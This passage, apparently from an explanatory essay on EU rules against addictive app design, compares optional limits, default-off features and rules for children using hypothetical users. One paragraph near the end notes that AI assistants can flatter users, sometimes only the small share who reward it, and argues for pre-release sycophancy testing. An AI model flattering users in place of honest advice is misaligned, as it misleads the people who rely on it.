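| No limit | +5 | −4 | 0 (stays away) |
| Optional limit | +5 (declines it) | −4 (declines it) | +0.9 (accepts it) |
| Limit for everyone | +3.3 | +0.9 | +0.9 |

An optional limit is ideal for Priya and does Ines no harm, but it doesn't help Owen. He believes the feed rarely hooks him, so he expects to gain 4 without the limit and only 2.7 with it, and he turns it down. He would accept it if he knew how often the feed hooks him, but then he would be in Priya's position.

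A compulsory limit leaves Owen 4.9 better off than no limit would, but leaves Ines 1.7 worse off because it often stops her before she has had enough. If all users were like one or the other and their gains and losses counted equally, the limit would do more good than harm once people like Owen made up more than about 26% of users. Ines could still object that she has done nothing wrong and that someone else's mistake is a poor reason to close her app.

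A regulator would also need to know how many users are like Owen, which it can't learn from usage data. With a limit of 30 posts instead of ten, Ines would lose much less, but Owen could waste much more time. The right limit depends on facts that differ between services and will change as the services do.

### Rules for children

The case for overriding choice is strongest for children, because adults already make many decisions for them and because they have had little time to learn how a service affects them. Smalley reports that the KIDS Act would bar under-13s from social media accounts and allow those aged 13 to 15 only "mini accounts" linked to a parent's, with a limit of an hour a day. For all under-18s, it would ban endless scroll without stopping points and push notifications during sleeping hours, and require AI companions and chatbots to be off by default. Earlier EU guidelines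 for platforms, summarised by EUbusiness, recommend disabling read receipts on minors' messages and "streaks", which reward people for using an app every day.

Growing up on cucumber partly created a lasting taste for it in spider mites. If growing up with a product does the same in people, that is another reason to protect children in particular, but nobody has shown that feeds or chatbots have this effect.

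Age is a crude guide to who needs protection. CFG describes vulnerability as a gradient on which everyone falls, and argues that laws built around fixed groups tend to miss people who are vulnerable because of their circumstances, such as isolation or a crisis. The Facebook and Instagram trials give this some support, because an age limit of 15 or 16 would have protected neither the young women who gained most from leaving Instagram nor the over-35s who gained most from leaving Facebook.

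Rules for children also affect adults, who have to prove their age. Simeon de Brouwer of the network European Digital Rights (EDRi) told Smalley that the KIDS Act would exclude people without identity documents, and that platforms should have to prove they are safe instead. He also objected on behalf of children, saying that Greta Thunberg could not have started her climate campaign without online services. CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, complained that the Commission had left the technical and security standards for later.

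These objections apply mainly to age checks and account bans. Requiring stopping points or disabling notifications at night would leave children free to speak and organise online. A platform that made these changes for all users wouldn't need to know anyone's age to do so.

### An off switch or an on switch

For adults, the Digital Fairness Act mostly relies on limits that people choose. Article 17 would require companies to let users switch off autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and certain AI interactions. The Commission considered having these features off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for EDRi, criticises that decision in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. She fears that companies will make off switches as tiresome as they made cookie banners, and that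 people will again blame the law.

An off switch suits Priya, who knows that she has a problem. Other people may need to be invited to use one, since most people set a limit when researchers offered them one, but few use the limits already on their phones. Companies would also have reasons to hide the switch. *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (Kitson, 2026) cites official data that 97% of popular platforms use "dark patterns", designs that trick people into unwanted choices. Article 29 of the act would ban designs that undermine the new duties, which should help if regulators enforce it.

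Turning the features off by default would reach more people without forbidding anything. Ines could turn autoplay on with one tap and lose almost nothing. Owen might too, since he sees no danger in it, but the search-engine experiment suggests that many people never reconsider a default.

Critics of nudges might object that this exploits inertia. One reply draws on Infante and colleagues' cafeteria example, in which something has to be at the front of the counter. Autoplay likewise has to start either on or off. At present the company chooses the default, and it may be trying to increase engagement. A regulator that chose differently would be replacing one default with another, and users could still change the setting.

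What people say they want also matters. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted such features to be opt-in. But people who answer consultations are not typical users, especially those who support action.

The act also protects consumers in circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome this test because it doesn't depend on fixed categories such as age or disability. Domínguez de Olazábal is more worried about ordinary states such as loneliness and exhaustion, which companies can detect and exploit. Nadia is rested on Sunday and lonely at nine in the evening, and her choices change with her mood, but her circumstances probably wouldn't be grave enough to qualify.

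### When a rule for everyone is easier to defend

If lock-in is the cause, neither switch helps much. Marta already has enough self-control, and turning off autoplay won't help her find out where her friends are meeting on Saturday. Only a change that affects her friends too can free her, and if they would all vote for it, imposing it wouldn't be paternalism. It would be like a rule against double parking, which drivers can support because each wants the others to obey it.

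But users rarely all agree, and many of the American students would not have paid for everyone to leave. A ban would free people like Marta, but it would also take the app away from people who are glad to have it. Smaller groups can sometimes get closer to agreement, as when the parents in one school class all decide to delay buying smartphones.

A regulator can also weaken lock-in without banning an app, by forbidding practices that make life worse for people who don't use it. TikTok, for example, hides comments from people who don't have an account. If Marta could read the weekend plans without joining, she would have less reason to join, and people who enjoy the app could keep using it.

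When users are mistaken, the least intrusive remedy is to correct them. An app could tell Owen on Monday how many posts he viewed last week and how well he slept on the nights he used it most, if he agreed to share that data. A label may not be enough to protect users from an assistant's flattery, since people often can't tell flattery from an honest opinion. Requiring developers to test for sycophancy before release is easier to defend than limiting use, because people who ask for advice usually want it to be good. The tests would have to cover small groups of users as well as averages, because a model can learn to flatter only the 2% of users who reward it.

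Regulators seldom know which of these causes applies, and Robertson and Blumstein recommend treating each remedy as an experiment and watching how animals respond. The year between the Digital Fairness Act's entry into force and its application would be a good time to do this. Platforms could turn addictive features off by default for a random half of their users, leave them on for the rest, and let everyone change the setting. After some months, researchers could compare the two groups' sleep and satisfaction, and how many in each had changed the setting.

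If most people left the features off and were no worse off, the case for an off default would be strong. If most turned them on and did just as well, an off switch would be enough. The hardest case would be if most people turned the features on and did worse. A regulator could then help them only by overruling their deliberate choice, and would first need to find out whether they knew how much that choice was harming them.
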